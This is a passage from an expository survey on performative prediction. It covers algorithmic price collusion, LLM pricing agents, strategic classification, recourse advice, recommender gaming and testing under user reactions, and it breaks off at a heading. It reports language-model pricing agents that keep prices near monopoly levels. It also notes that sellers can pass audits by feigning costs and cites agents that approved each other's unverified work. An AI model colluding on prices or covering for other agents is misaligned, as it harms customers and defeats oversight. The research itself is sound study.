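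Low external regret does not guarantee competitive prices. Suppose two shops always charge the same price, which varies at random so that the chance of a price above x cents is 36/x, for x between 36 and 99. The average price is then about 73 cents, and each shop earns between 36 and 37 cents per round. Neither shop could have earned more by charging a constant price. A constant price of 50 cents, for example, would have won about 72% of the sales and earned about 36 cents per round. Both shops therefore have no external regret, although each could have nearly doubled its earnings by lowering its price by 1 cent in every round.

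Common algorithms do not usually fall into this pattern. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers also reach competitive prices if both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) extends this to markets where the more expensive seller keeps some customers. In the paper's simulations, high prices persisted only when a few sellers all ran identical copies of certain algorithms, including UCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible payoff. Identical copies of UCB tend to try the same prices at the same time, so none of them learns how much it would gain by undercutting the others. The effect largely disappeared with more than three sellers, or when the sellers used different algorithms.

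### Low swap regret as a legal test

American courts have interpreted antitrust law as requiring an agreement between sellers, but algorithms can reach high prices without one. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues ran an experiment with two Q-learning programs, which learn each action's long-term reward by trial and error. The programs learned to keep prices high by answering price cuts with cuts of their own. Hartline points out that inspecting their source code would reveal no intent to collude.

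Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators check sellers' data for low swap regret. Chassang and Ortner proposed something similar in 2023. Any seller can meet this standard on its own by choosing a suitable algorithm, and it can still use private information about demand. The regulator uses the seller's records to estimate what other prices would have earned. Because it doesn't know the seller's costs, it assumes the cost that gives the lowest regret. The seller fails if even that lowest regret is at least twice the permitted level.

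The test may need a lot of data. Suppose a seller has 10 possible prices and charges each at least 5% of the time, and the permitted regret is 10% of the maximum price. For a 5% chance of error, Hartline's bound is roughly 21 million rounds, ignoring constants, with one customer per round.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that the seller try every price. It also shows that a rival can manipulate a seller that has low external regret but not low swap regret into charging prices above the competitive level, which is a reason to test for swap regret. But a seller can pass the paper's audit by pretending to have higher costs. If two shops with no costs priced as though the product cost them 50 cents, they would settle just above 50 cents, and the regulator would find little regret at an assumed cost of 50 cents. This can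 also happen by accident. Hartline describes a simulation in which Q-learning sellers settled on prices that looked competitive for sellers with higher costs.

### One seller learns and the other optimises

The guarantee also fails if only one seller has low swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a market where the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second looks for a profitable policy against it.

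Even a crude policy works well for the second shop. Suppose it picks a price at random between 0 and 1 euro in every round and ignores what the first shop does. In every round, the first shop then makes a sale at a price of x euros with probability 1 − x, so it learns to charge 50 cents and earns an average of 25 cents per round. The second shop has the lower price half the time, at an average of 25 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents per round. Together they earn 37.5 cents per round, which is the average price customers pay.

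If the second shop looks for something better, it will presumably settle on a policy that earns at least 12.5 cents. The average price cannot be lower than either shop's earnings, so it must then be at least 12.5 cents as well. (The published proof uses looser estimates and guarantees only about 1 cent. That figure stays the same however finely prices are divided, while the competitive price tends to zero.)

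The most profitable policy uses roughly the random prices described earlier, where the chance of a price above x cents is 36/x. The first shop then earns about 36 cents per round at any price from 36 to 98 cents, and a slight adjustment to the probabilities makes 98 cents its best choice. The table gives approximate figures in cents.

| Second shop's policy | First shop charges | First shop earns | Second shop earns | Average price |
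|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low swap regret | 1–2 | up to 1 | up to 1 | 1–2 |
| Uniformly random price | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Best random prices | 98 | 36 | 36 | 73 |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best policy numerically for up to 200 price levels, and the average price stayed close to 2/e, or 74%, of the monopoly price.

Neither shop has a reason to change its algorithm, provided the first has no swap regret. The first shop is already close to its best response, because it cannot reliably undercut a price it cannot predict, and a lower price would gain sales but earn less on each. The second shop already earns its Stackelberg value, which is the most any policy can earn it over the long run. It could earn 97 cents per round for a while by charging 97 cents, but the first shop would soon learn to charge less.

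The second shop makes no threats, because its prices never depend on what the first shop does. The first shop's algorithm discourages price cuts by responding to them, but it responds only because a lower price has become more profitable.

The first shop would pass an audit and the second would fail. With the first shop's price held at 98 cents, the second could have earned 97 cents instead of 36 by always charging 97, so its external regret is about 61 cents per round. Its policy regret is close to zero, because the first shop would have cut its price too. The second shop could pass the audit only by giving up most of its profit, so the audit penalises a seller for taking its rival's reactions into account. This benefits customers, but it also makes profit-seeking sellers unlikely to meet the standard voluntarily.

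### A fast rival for slow learners

The guarantee applies to the long run, which may be too far away to matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard algorithms in every pairing, including each against itself, for 10 million periods. Two sellers each had a cost of 0.10 per unit and chose from 21 prices up to 0.36. In each period, the seller with the lower price sold 1,000 units. Prices up to 0.126 counted as competitive.

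Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling. Prices became competitive within 10,000 periods when both algorithms used the rival's price to work out what any other price would have earned. When neither did, this took a median of 600,000 periods, which is more than 11 years at one price change every ten minutes, the average reported for Amazon in 2018.

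Bichler and colleagues then matched Gemini 3 Flash, a language model made by Google, against four of the slower algorithms. Every 25 periods, the model received a summary of how each of its prices had performed and set the probability of charging each price in the next 25. It did not see its rival's prices. Over 2,000 periods, it took an average of 71% to 72% of the sellers' combined profit against each opponent, with ten runs per pairing.

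It did this mainly by undercutting opponents that were still experimenting with high prices. In the last tenth of the periods, it had the lower price 57% to 60% of the time. Customers kept 72% to 84% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 95% when two copies of this language-model seller competed.

These results are consistent with the algorithms' guarantees. For 21 prices and 2,000 periods, the EXP3 bound allows external regret of up to 47% of the maximum profit per period. One of the four opponents used Blum and Mansour's construction, which has no swap regret in the long run, but it did no better than the others.

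Algorithms with full feedback can remove the language model's advantage. Bichler and colleagues tested some of them against a language model that saw its rival's prices and set a new price every period. One, called coin betting, stayed one or two steps below the language model's price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped trying to keep prices high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Another, which best-responds to an estimate of the rival's price, took 54% over 100 periods. Each result comes from a single run, and the language model was set up differently from the one that had earned 71% to 72%.

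### When both sellers are language models

When two copies of this second set-up competed, prices stayed high and customers kept only 15% of the possible gains. Each copy received the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. Changing how the same model received information and set prices could therefore turn a competitive market into one close to monopoly.

To find out which change mattered, Bichler and colleagues altered the set-up step by step in a market where the more expensive seller keeps some customers. Having the model give probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw record with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Making all these changes and letting the model update only every 50 periods left 13% of the excess. Each version had only five runs, and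 results varied widely in some versions.

The models' written notes also changed. With raw records and visible rival prices, 96% to 99% of the notes mentioned the rival, for example the danger of a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, only 3% to 6% did. The notes may not reveal why a model chose a price, but an earlier experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer suggests that they can affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that when Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war and restarted the simulations, the agent charged more.

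Prices can stay above the competitive level even when one seller cannot see its rival's prices. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that received its rival's prices with one that received only its own results. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its sales that it could charge almost as much. The average price in the last 100 periods was 0.26, and the second model earned 71% of the profit. When both models received each other's prices, the average was 0.356.

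High prices can also arise when the rival is simple. One language model faced a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third period on, the language model matched the program's price. Each tie gave both sellers half the customers, which the program counted as a sale, so it raised its price again. Both prices reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

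Bichler and colleagues measured regret against the rival's recorded prices, which they note is external regret, not policy regret. At the ceiling, each seller earns 130 per period. With the rival's price held fixed, a seller would earn 247 by pricing one step lower, so the external regret is 117 per period. But the program would have responded to a lower price, so this figure does not show whether a lasting price cut would have increased earnings.

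### More sellers, new partners and penalties

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number and type of sellers, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted "patient" sellers to maximise long-run profit and "myopic" ones to maximise immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Three patient | 36% |
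| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

Adding a third seller raised prices, but adding more eventually lowered them. Differences between sellers in patience, data or type of algorithm also lowered prices. A difference in model size did not lower them, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Bichler and colleagues found a less regular pattern in single runs. With three language-model sellers, prices repeatedly collapsed and recovered, but with four, they stayed at the ceiling from period 74.

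Replacing a seller might also disrupt high prices, but the closest evidence for language models comes from outside markets. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one of two agents that habitually approved each other's unverified work. When approval was still rewarded, the habit often returned within five rounds.

Garra compared three ways of lowering prices, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The figures are for a prompt that warns sellers not to undermine profitability.

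| Intervention | Index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The sellers did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. To apply the formula, a regulator would need to know the competitive price, which requires information about costs and demand. The third seller had the largest effect, but part of that was ordinary competition for customers. Garra ran each condition only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

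Without any intervention, the index was −0.17 when the prompt encouraged experiments and mentioned that lower prices increase sales. The choice of prompt therefore affected the index more than the warning or the damages did.

### What counts as collusion

The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Many economists share this view and attribute other prices above the competitive level to firms failing to optimise. The two shops described by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues fit neither account. They do not punish each other, and each is close to its best response, yet customers pay nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

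Abada and colleagues, quoted by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, define algorithmic collusion by its outcome, because high prices harm customers whatever strategy produces them. Keppo and colleagues also favour judging by prices, because nobody can yet reliably tell why a language model chose a particular price. They add that competition authorities already judge human managers by their conduct, without access to their thoughts.

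Hartline avoids defining collusion by defining competitive behaviour instead. A seller may charge a high price to get its rivals to raise theirs, or because it doesn't know any better, and its data can look the same in both cases. Neither seller is competitive by the swap-regret standard, but it is debatable whether either is colluding. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" in their work on language models because of its legal meaning.

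The outcome is a better measure of harm to customers, but it does not show who is responsible. In the two-shop example, the first shop benefits from high prices while doing what the proposed audit requires. Anyone applying a rule based only on prices would have to penalise that shop too, or explain why only the second is at fault.

### What simulated markets leave out

Simulations let researchers calculate the competitive and monopoly prices exactly. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner argue that if algorithms don't sustain high prices in a simple, stable market, they are unlikely to do so in one where costs and demand keep changing. The argument is plausible for the algorithms they tested, but it offers little reassurance about language models, which have sustained high prices even in the simplest market.

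The reverse inference is also uncertain. Real sellers manage stocks and many products, change prices at different times, and serve customers who have to search for offers. Any of these could make it harder to coordinate on a high price or to notice that undercutting would be profitable. The language-model experiments are also short, often 300 periods, and their results depend on the model and the prompt.

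Field evidence is still limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This finding fits the simulations in which identical algorithms kept prices high. Comparable data on language models do not yet exist because sellers have only recently begun to use them to set prices.

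## Users who adapt to a deployed model

Pricing software can track every price change a rival makes. Job applicants, email senders and music listeners usually know much less about the systems that evaluate them, but they care about the result and can change the data those systems receive.

### A published rule

A school looking for promising pupils might notice that children from homes with many books do better. If it publishes this as an admission rule, parents can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two moves. First, a "jury" publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The jury's score is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features.

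Suppose the number of books families own is spread evenly between 0 and 200, and a child does well exactly when the home has more than 100. A book costs 5 euros and a place at the school is worth 200 euros to every family, so a family will buy up to 40 books to get in. The table shows how accurate three cut-offs are on last year's records and after families respond.

| Cut-off | On last year's records | After families respond |
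|---|---|---|
| 100 books | 100% | 80% |
| 120 books | 90% | 90% |
| 140 books | 80% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 100, families who own 60 to 100 books buy enough to qualify, and the school misjudges 20% of applicants. A cut-off of 140 keeps these families out, because they would need more than 40 extra books. Ranking the three cut-offs by last year's records therefore puts them in exactly the wrong order.

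Refitting the rule every year leads the school to a stable rule that is not optimal, even if the school learns how every applicant turned out. At first, all the children whose families bought books to reach the cut-off do badly, so the school raises the cut-off slightly, and families buy more books to meet it. At a cut-off of 120, half the children in this group do well, and raising the cut-off further no longer improves accuracy on the school's own data.

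The optimal rule also makes families with 100 to 140 books spend 100 euros on average to get places that their children merited anyway. If half the families can't afford any extra books, and the school doesn't know which, every cut-off from 100 to 140 is 90% accurate. At 100, all the mistakes are admissions of richer children who will struggle, and raising the cut-off to 140 replaces them with rejections of poorer children who would have done well.

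Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", meaning the cost of a change is one function of the new features minus another function of the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. The cost of buying books has this form. The jury needs labelled examples and a good estimate of the costs. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming, the method beat a standard classifier even when the gaming was mild and the cost estimate was somewhat wrong.

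For general costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum unless P = PLS, which would mean that every problem of finding a local optimum by step-by-step improvement could be solved efficiently.

### Gaming and improvement

Buying books and not reading them is gaming, because it changes a feature without changing the child's prospects. It counts as improvement if the family reads the books and the child does better as a result.

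Suppose that owning more than 100 books makes children do well, no matter when the family bought them. With a cut-off of 100, families who own 60 to 100 books buy more, and 70% of all children do well. With a cut-off of 140, those families don't buy more, and only 50% do well. Both rules predict these outcomes perfectly, so the school has no reason to prefer the first on accuracy. The score that Hardt and colleagues use would even favour the second, because it is based on the books that children's families owned originally. A designer who treats all adaptation as gaming can therefore discourage improvement.

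### Two regrets that conflict

Low external regret can be the wrong target for a learner that faces repeated gaming. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) studies a spam filter whose senders know the current filter and can reword each message slightly to get it through. Senders think only about the current message. Rewording never turns spam into legitimate mail, so it is pure gaming.

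Their main example has two filters, here called A and B. The table shows how often each would make a mistake.

| Filter | On mail written for A | On mail written for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 25% |

Filter B makes fewer mistakes than filter A on the same mail, whichever filter the senders wrote for. But a company that deploys B misclassifies 25% of its mail, compared with 20% for a company that deploys A. B does well on mail written for A because no spammer has reworded anything to get past B. A does badly on mail written for B because three quarters of all mail is legitimate but needs slight rewording to pass A, and its senders have no reason to reword it when B is deployed.

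If the learner uses A in n of T rounds, its expected external regret is 0.15n. Its regret when users may respond to the alternative, which Chen and colleagues call Stackelberg regret, is 0.05(T − n). The learner can keep external regret low only by almost always using B, which makes Stackelberg regret high. For any n, at least one of the two regrets is 3.75% of T or more. The shop choosing between fair and high prices faced a similar conflict, but its customers remembered the previous two days, whereas here nobody remembers anything.

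The conflict arises because users' responses help one filter and hurt the other. Chen and colleagues prove that if users always respond to a rule in the way that is worst for that rule, Stackelberg regret is at most external regret, so an algorithm with low external regret also has low Stackelberg regret. If users always respond in the way that is best for the rule, Stackelberg regret is at least external regret and can be high even when external regret is low.

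Their algorithm, Grinder, keeps Stackelberg regret low by using a known limit, δ, on how far senders can alter a message. The message that arrived is therefore within 2δ of the one the sender would have written for any other filter. A filter whose boundary is more than 2δ from the message that arrived would treat both versions alike, so the learner can work out that filter's loss, including the effect of the sender's reaction. Regret grows like √T, multiplied by a factor that depends on how finely the responses divide up the possible filters, and Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better. The method is mainly of theoretical interest because its running time grows like T^d for d features, even with a fast subroutine for computing volumes.

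### Listeners who train their recommender

Models of gaming assume that people form a view of how a system works and act on it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so participants' behaviour did not affect its choices.

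The conditions differed only in their instructions. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

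Participants who were told that likes mattered rated 2.9 more songs than those given no information, while those told that listening time mattered rated 3.0 fewer. The first group averaged 11.7 rated songs and the second 6.4, a difference of about 80%. Promising participants recommendations added 3.6 ratings, 3.0 skips within five seconds and 6.9 other clicks on the player. Participants also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song on average, as if they were hurrying through the music to give more feedback.

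Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, people who hear that likes matter might click "like" for that reason alone. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions didn't mention: the message about listening time reduced ratings, and the promise of recommendations increased clicks. Each participant also heard only one version of the study's purpose, so would have had trouble guessing what was being compared.

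These replies make a pure demand effect unlikely, but they don't show that participants were planning ahead. If people used the information to shape their recommendations, it should have had more influence on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, which surprised them. The promise may have made some participants more engaged in general. However, the promise had a larger effect on the ratings of people who often use music services, who presumably have more to gain from good recommendations.

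In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely across ten sessions. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, used private browsing to look something up without affecting their recommendations, or kept several accounts so that links from friends would not affect them.

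The songs were random, so a platform that took likes as a measure of enjoyment would have misread this experiment. The same problem can affect a comparison between two recommenders, because users may give the new one more likes either when they prefer its suggestions or when they are working harder to correct them.

### Help that starts at a cut-off

Sometimes the people who react to a score are those who receive it, not those it describes. From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a prediction of whether each middle-school pupil would graduate on time, and the state recommended that schools attend first to pupils in the high-risk category. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of records to test whether the system changed outcomes. They compared pupils just on either side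 of the high-risk cut-off, who are alike except for the label.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite the same data as an example of outcomes that jump at a cut-off, but this estimate does not support so strong a claim. If the jump is real, the usual conditions for retraining to converge do not hold here, just as they did not for the drivers with a 50% cut-off.

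The scores were accurate. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 70% of high-risk pupils. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts, since five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts.

The small and uncertain effect doesn't show that help is useless, either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Records from the system, which ended in 2023, can be used to test whether the label made a difference, but not whether schools responded to it with anything that could have worked.

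### Advice that stops working

Rejected applicants often want advice on how to get accepted next time. Researchers call this advice recourse. It can fail if many applicants follow it and the company then refits the model it uses to judge them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the example of a company hiring software engineers. The company's model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or an active page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. An applicant can follow advice to be more active on GitHub by installing a tool that posts something every day. Once enough applicants do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and the refitted model no longer uses it.

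This is advice to game the model, but advice that leads to real improvement can fail too. In another of their examples, half the applicants have a degree. All the degree holders have an active GitHub page, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only those 45% have an active page. The company invites anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor an active page. It advises the rejected applicants to get a degree.

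Suppose they all do. The degree makes 18% of them qualified, when none were before. They now also have active pages, so on paper they look the same as the original graduates. If they make up 20% of the data for the next model, the share of people with this profile who are qualified falls from 55% to 43%. The refitted model then rejects everyone with that profile, including the original graduates, who did nothing differently. The returning applicants need to make up only about 7% of the data for this to happen.

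König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts every profile that the old one accepted, whatever the mix of old and new data. They assume that the company fits the best possible model, keeps its acceptance threshold, and faces no hidden factor that influences several variables at once. Under these assumptions, advice can be invalid for only two reasons, both involving features that are effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. The advice may tell people to change such a feature, or either the decision or the advice may depend on one. The second reason applies in the degree example, where the lack of an active page had singled out people with low hidden ability.

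A company can rule out both problems by using only causes of qualification in its model and its advice, but its predictions may then become much less accurate. If it keeps the other features in the model and merely advises people to change causes, the advice is still valid under either of two further conditions:

- The hidden influences are new each time. König and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric patient who asks for a day out, where the weather affects the risk and changes from day to day.
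- The hidden influences stay the same, but their combined effect can be worked out equally well from the features before and after the change. This holds in many simple models, such as linear ones with additive noise.

Neither condition holds in the degree example. The applicants' hidden ability stays the same, and GitHub activity reveals it only for people without a degree.

In simulations based on college admissions data, standard recourse methods told applicants to change a variable that was an effect of the outcome, not a cause. Refitting the model then cut the acceptance rate among those who complied by nearly 80%. Refitting did not lower the acceptance rate for people who followed advice aimed at improving the outcome itself, either in these simulations or in five artificial settings. The simulations deliberately made the effect variable easier to change, so the 80% figure shows how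 badly standard advice can fail, not how badly it usually does.

### Assistants and preferences that respond

An assistant that has to learn what someone wants also relies on an assumption about how that person behaves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI assistant who share a reward. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't observe and takes an action, which the assistant sees and responds to. Regret compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, given the preferences that arose.

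Efficient algorithms can earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a term that grows like T^(3/4). If the two agree on a code beforehand, the term grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed in advance. The person must also follow a prescribed algorithm, which is a strong assumption.

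If preferences can depend on what has happened so far, regret can grow in proportion to T. Imagine that a person wants coffee, tea or water, can signal only by pressing one of two buttons, and gets a reward of 1 if the assistant brings the right drink. The argument has three steps:

1. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, by using the two buttons for the two most frequent wishes.
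2. For the pair to get a particular drink right more than half the time, at least one button must make the assistant bring that drink more than half the time. Two buttons can do this for at most two drinks, so at least one drink arrives correctly no more than half the time.
3. An adversary who knows both algorithms and the history can work out which drink that is, and make the person want it.

The pair is therefore right at most half the time on average, and its regret is at least T/6. With N possible preferences and N − 1 signals, the bound is (N − 2)T/(2N). The proof assumes that the person and the assistant make their random choices independently. If they shared fresh random numbers that the adversary couldn't see, they could agree on a random drink to leave out each round, and would be right two thirds of the time whatever the person wanted.

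With three drinks, this argument does not contradict the 63% guarantee, because being right half the time is still 75% of two thirds. With five drinks and four buttons, it does contradict the guarantee, because the best pair is right at least 80% of the time and 63% of 80% is slightly more than half.

The guarantee still holds if a person's tastes change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Someone who wants tea because the assistant has brought coffee all week violates this assumption, although that alone probably does little harm. The theorem requires a person whose wishes follow the pair's weakest point in every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not establish how much regret milder reactions would cause.

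## Tests that let the environment respond

Theory can limit the damage that reactions do, but only tests can show how strongly real users or rivals react. Most tests hold somebody's behaviour fixed, so they can produce an accurate figure without showing what would happen if a company's new system replaced the old one for everyone.

| Test | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on logged data | The new model's loss on data that the old model produced | All reactions to the new model |
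| Regret on the observed path | The gain from other actions, with the environment's recorded behaviour held fixed | All reactions to those other actions |
| Randomised trial within one market | The difference between treated and untreated users while both are present | Effects of treating everyone, including those that spill over to untreated users |
| Switching whole markets or time blocks | The effect of changing the system for everyone there | Reactions slower than the trial, and spillovers between markets or blocks |
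| Simulated users or rivals | The result if people react as the simulation assumes | Reactions missing from the simulation |
| Opponents that optimise against the system | The worst result those opponents can find | Stronger opponents, and the reactions of ordinary users |

### What logs can answer

A replay test runs a new model θ on stored data and measures its loss. If model φ was in use when the data was collected, the test estimates DPR(φ, θ), not the performative risk PR(θ). The two are equal if nobody reacts. Otherwise, replay can rank models wrongly. In the bank example, it would favour a replacement that looks better than the optimal model on current data but would do more harm once deployed.

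Regret on the observed path is external regret, so it does not account for how the environment would have responded to different actions. For example, the language models that held prices at the ceiling had high external regret, although a price cut might have gained them little once their rivals responded.

An analyst can sometimes use an old system's logs to estimate how people reacted to its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the prediction each person received as an extra feature and learns how the outcome depends on it, which lets the analyst estimate what other predictions would have caused. This can work if the old predictions were partly random, or if they came in a few grades, such as "high risk" and "low risk". But if the old model was a smooth function of the features with no randomness, people with the same features always received the same prediction,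 so the analyst may not be able to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. The company therefore has to record its predictions in advance, and preferably randomise some of them. The method also assumes that predictions change only outcomes, so it would miss applicants who change their features to get a better score.

### How far off a pre-deployment figure can be

The inequality that Jagadeesan and colleagues use to discard models also limits the error of a replay test. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and let ε be the sensitivity of the distribution map. The derivation takes two steps:

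1. Replacing φ with θ moves the data by at most ε|θ − φ| on average. It is therefore possible to pair the old data points with new ones so that the average distance within a pair is no larger than this.
2. Within each pair, the loss of θ differs by at most L times the distance.

Averaging over the pairs gives

|PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)| ≤ Lε|θ − φ|

Suppose a gym tells its members each morning how full it will be at 6 p.m. It has forecast 70% every day, but attendance has always been 62%. The loss is the error in percentage points, so L is 1. On the logged data, a forecast of 62% has no error, while the old forecast is off by 8 points. But some members will come because the new forecast is lower. If lowering the forecast by one point adds at most 0.3 points to attendance, ε is 0.3, and the new forecast will be wrong by at most 1 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. This is less than the old error of 8 points,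 so the gym can safely switch.

If ε is 1.2, the limit is 9.6 points, so the bound cannot show whether the new forecast is better or worse than the old one. In general, the bound guarantees an improvement only if Lε|θ − φ| is smaller than the new model's advantage on the logged data. If Lε|θ − φ| exceeds the whole range of the loss, the bound gives no information.

The bound also requires ε, which is hard to obtain. Suppose the gym once lowered its forecast from 75% to 70%, and attendance rose by 1.5 points. Then ε is at least 0.3, but members might react more strongly to a forecast of 62%. If many of them stay away whenever the forecast is above 65%, attendance jumps at that point and no finite ε exists.

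The distance |θ − φ| is also a problem for neural networks, because two networks can have very different parameters and still make the same predictions. The bound can then be huge even though nobody would notice a change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a version by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures sensitivity by the change in predictions instead. That makes more sense where people see only the predictions, but someone still has to find out how strongly people react.

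### Performative power

A company whose choices hardly affect anyone can rely on replay. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can affect people. Let U be a set of participants, z(u) the present data of participant u, and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the company took action f. The company's performative power is

P = max_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

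It is the largest average change that any available action could cause. An investigator has to choose the participants, the actions, the data and the measure of distance. For a video site, the participants could be viewers, with hours watched as the data, or video makers, with the length of their videos as the data.

Performative power limits what a company can gain by steering people. Suppose no forecast could change the gym's attendance by more than 1 point on average, so P is 1. Compare the forecast that fits current data best with the one that would do best after deployment. The reaction can add at most 1 point to the first one's error and take at most 1 point off the second's. Fitting current data therefore costs the gym at most 2 points, or 2LP in general. (Hardt and colleagues prove a limit of 4LP, which also covers data from an earlier model.)

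They also find that competition can reduce performative power to zero. In their model, two companies are enough if their services are perfect substitutes and people always choose the better offer. As in the pricing models, that result depends on strong assumptions. In another setting they study, many companies share the same population equally. Each has little power alone, and together they approach a stable predictive model, whereas colluding companies would choose an optimal one.

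Because P is a maximum over actions, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P. Investigators can sometimes measure such an effect without an experiment. When two items on a platform have almost equal scores, which one appears first is close to random, so comparing them shows how much position matters.

### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power experimentally, without the search engines' cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page became visible. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

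Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. Eye-catching elements such as shopping boxes and advertisements also drew clicks away from it. On searches that brought up a shopping box, the box, the advertisements and a one-place drop together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Click data would therefore support whichever of the tested orders a search engine used, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of these orders as close to performatively stable. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, however, because its first choice attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

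The experiment was motivated by a European antitrust case in which the Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that 80% of the rival's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. Taking four fifths of the 66% effect as an average for the two positions gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. Because the case concerned shopping boxes rather than advertisements, the effect measured without advertisements, 53%, is more relevant, and it lowers the estimate to about 24%.

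Both figures assume that the arrangement of one search does not affect what people do in other searches. The changes were small, partly to make this plausible. In the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing ended after a week because users noticed that the results had got worse. The 85 participants in the swap experiment were also personal contacts of the researchers, not a random sample. The experiment measures only how searchers react. With so few participants, it could not show how websites would respond to losing half their visitors, for example by rewriting their pages, buying advertisements or closing.

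### From some users to everyone

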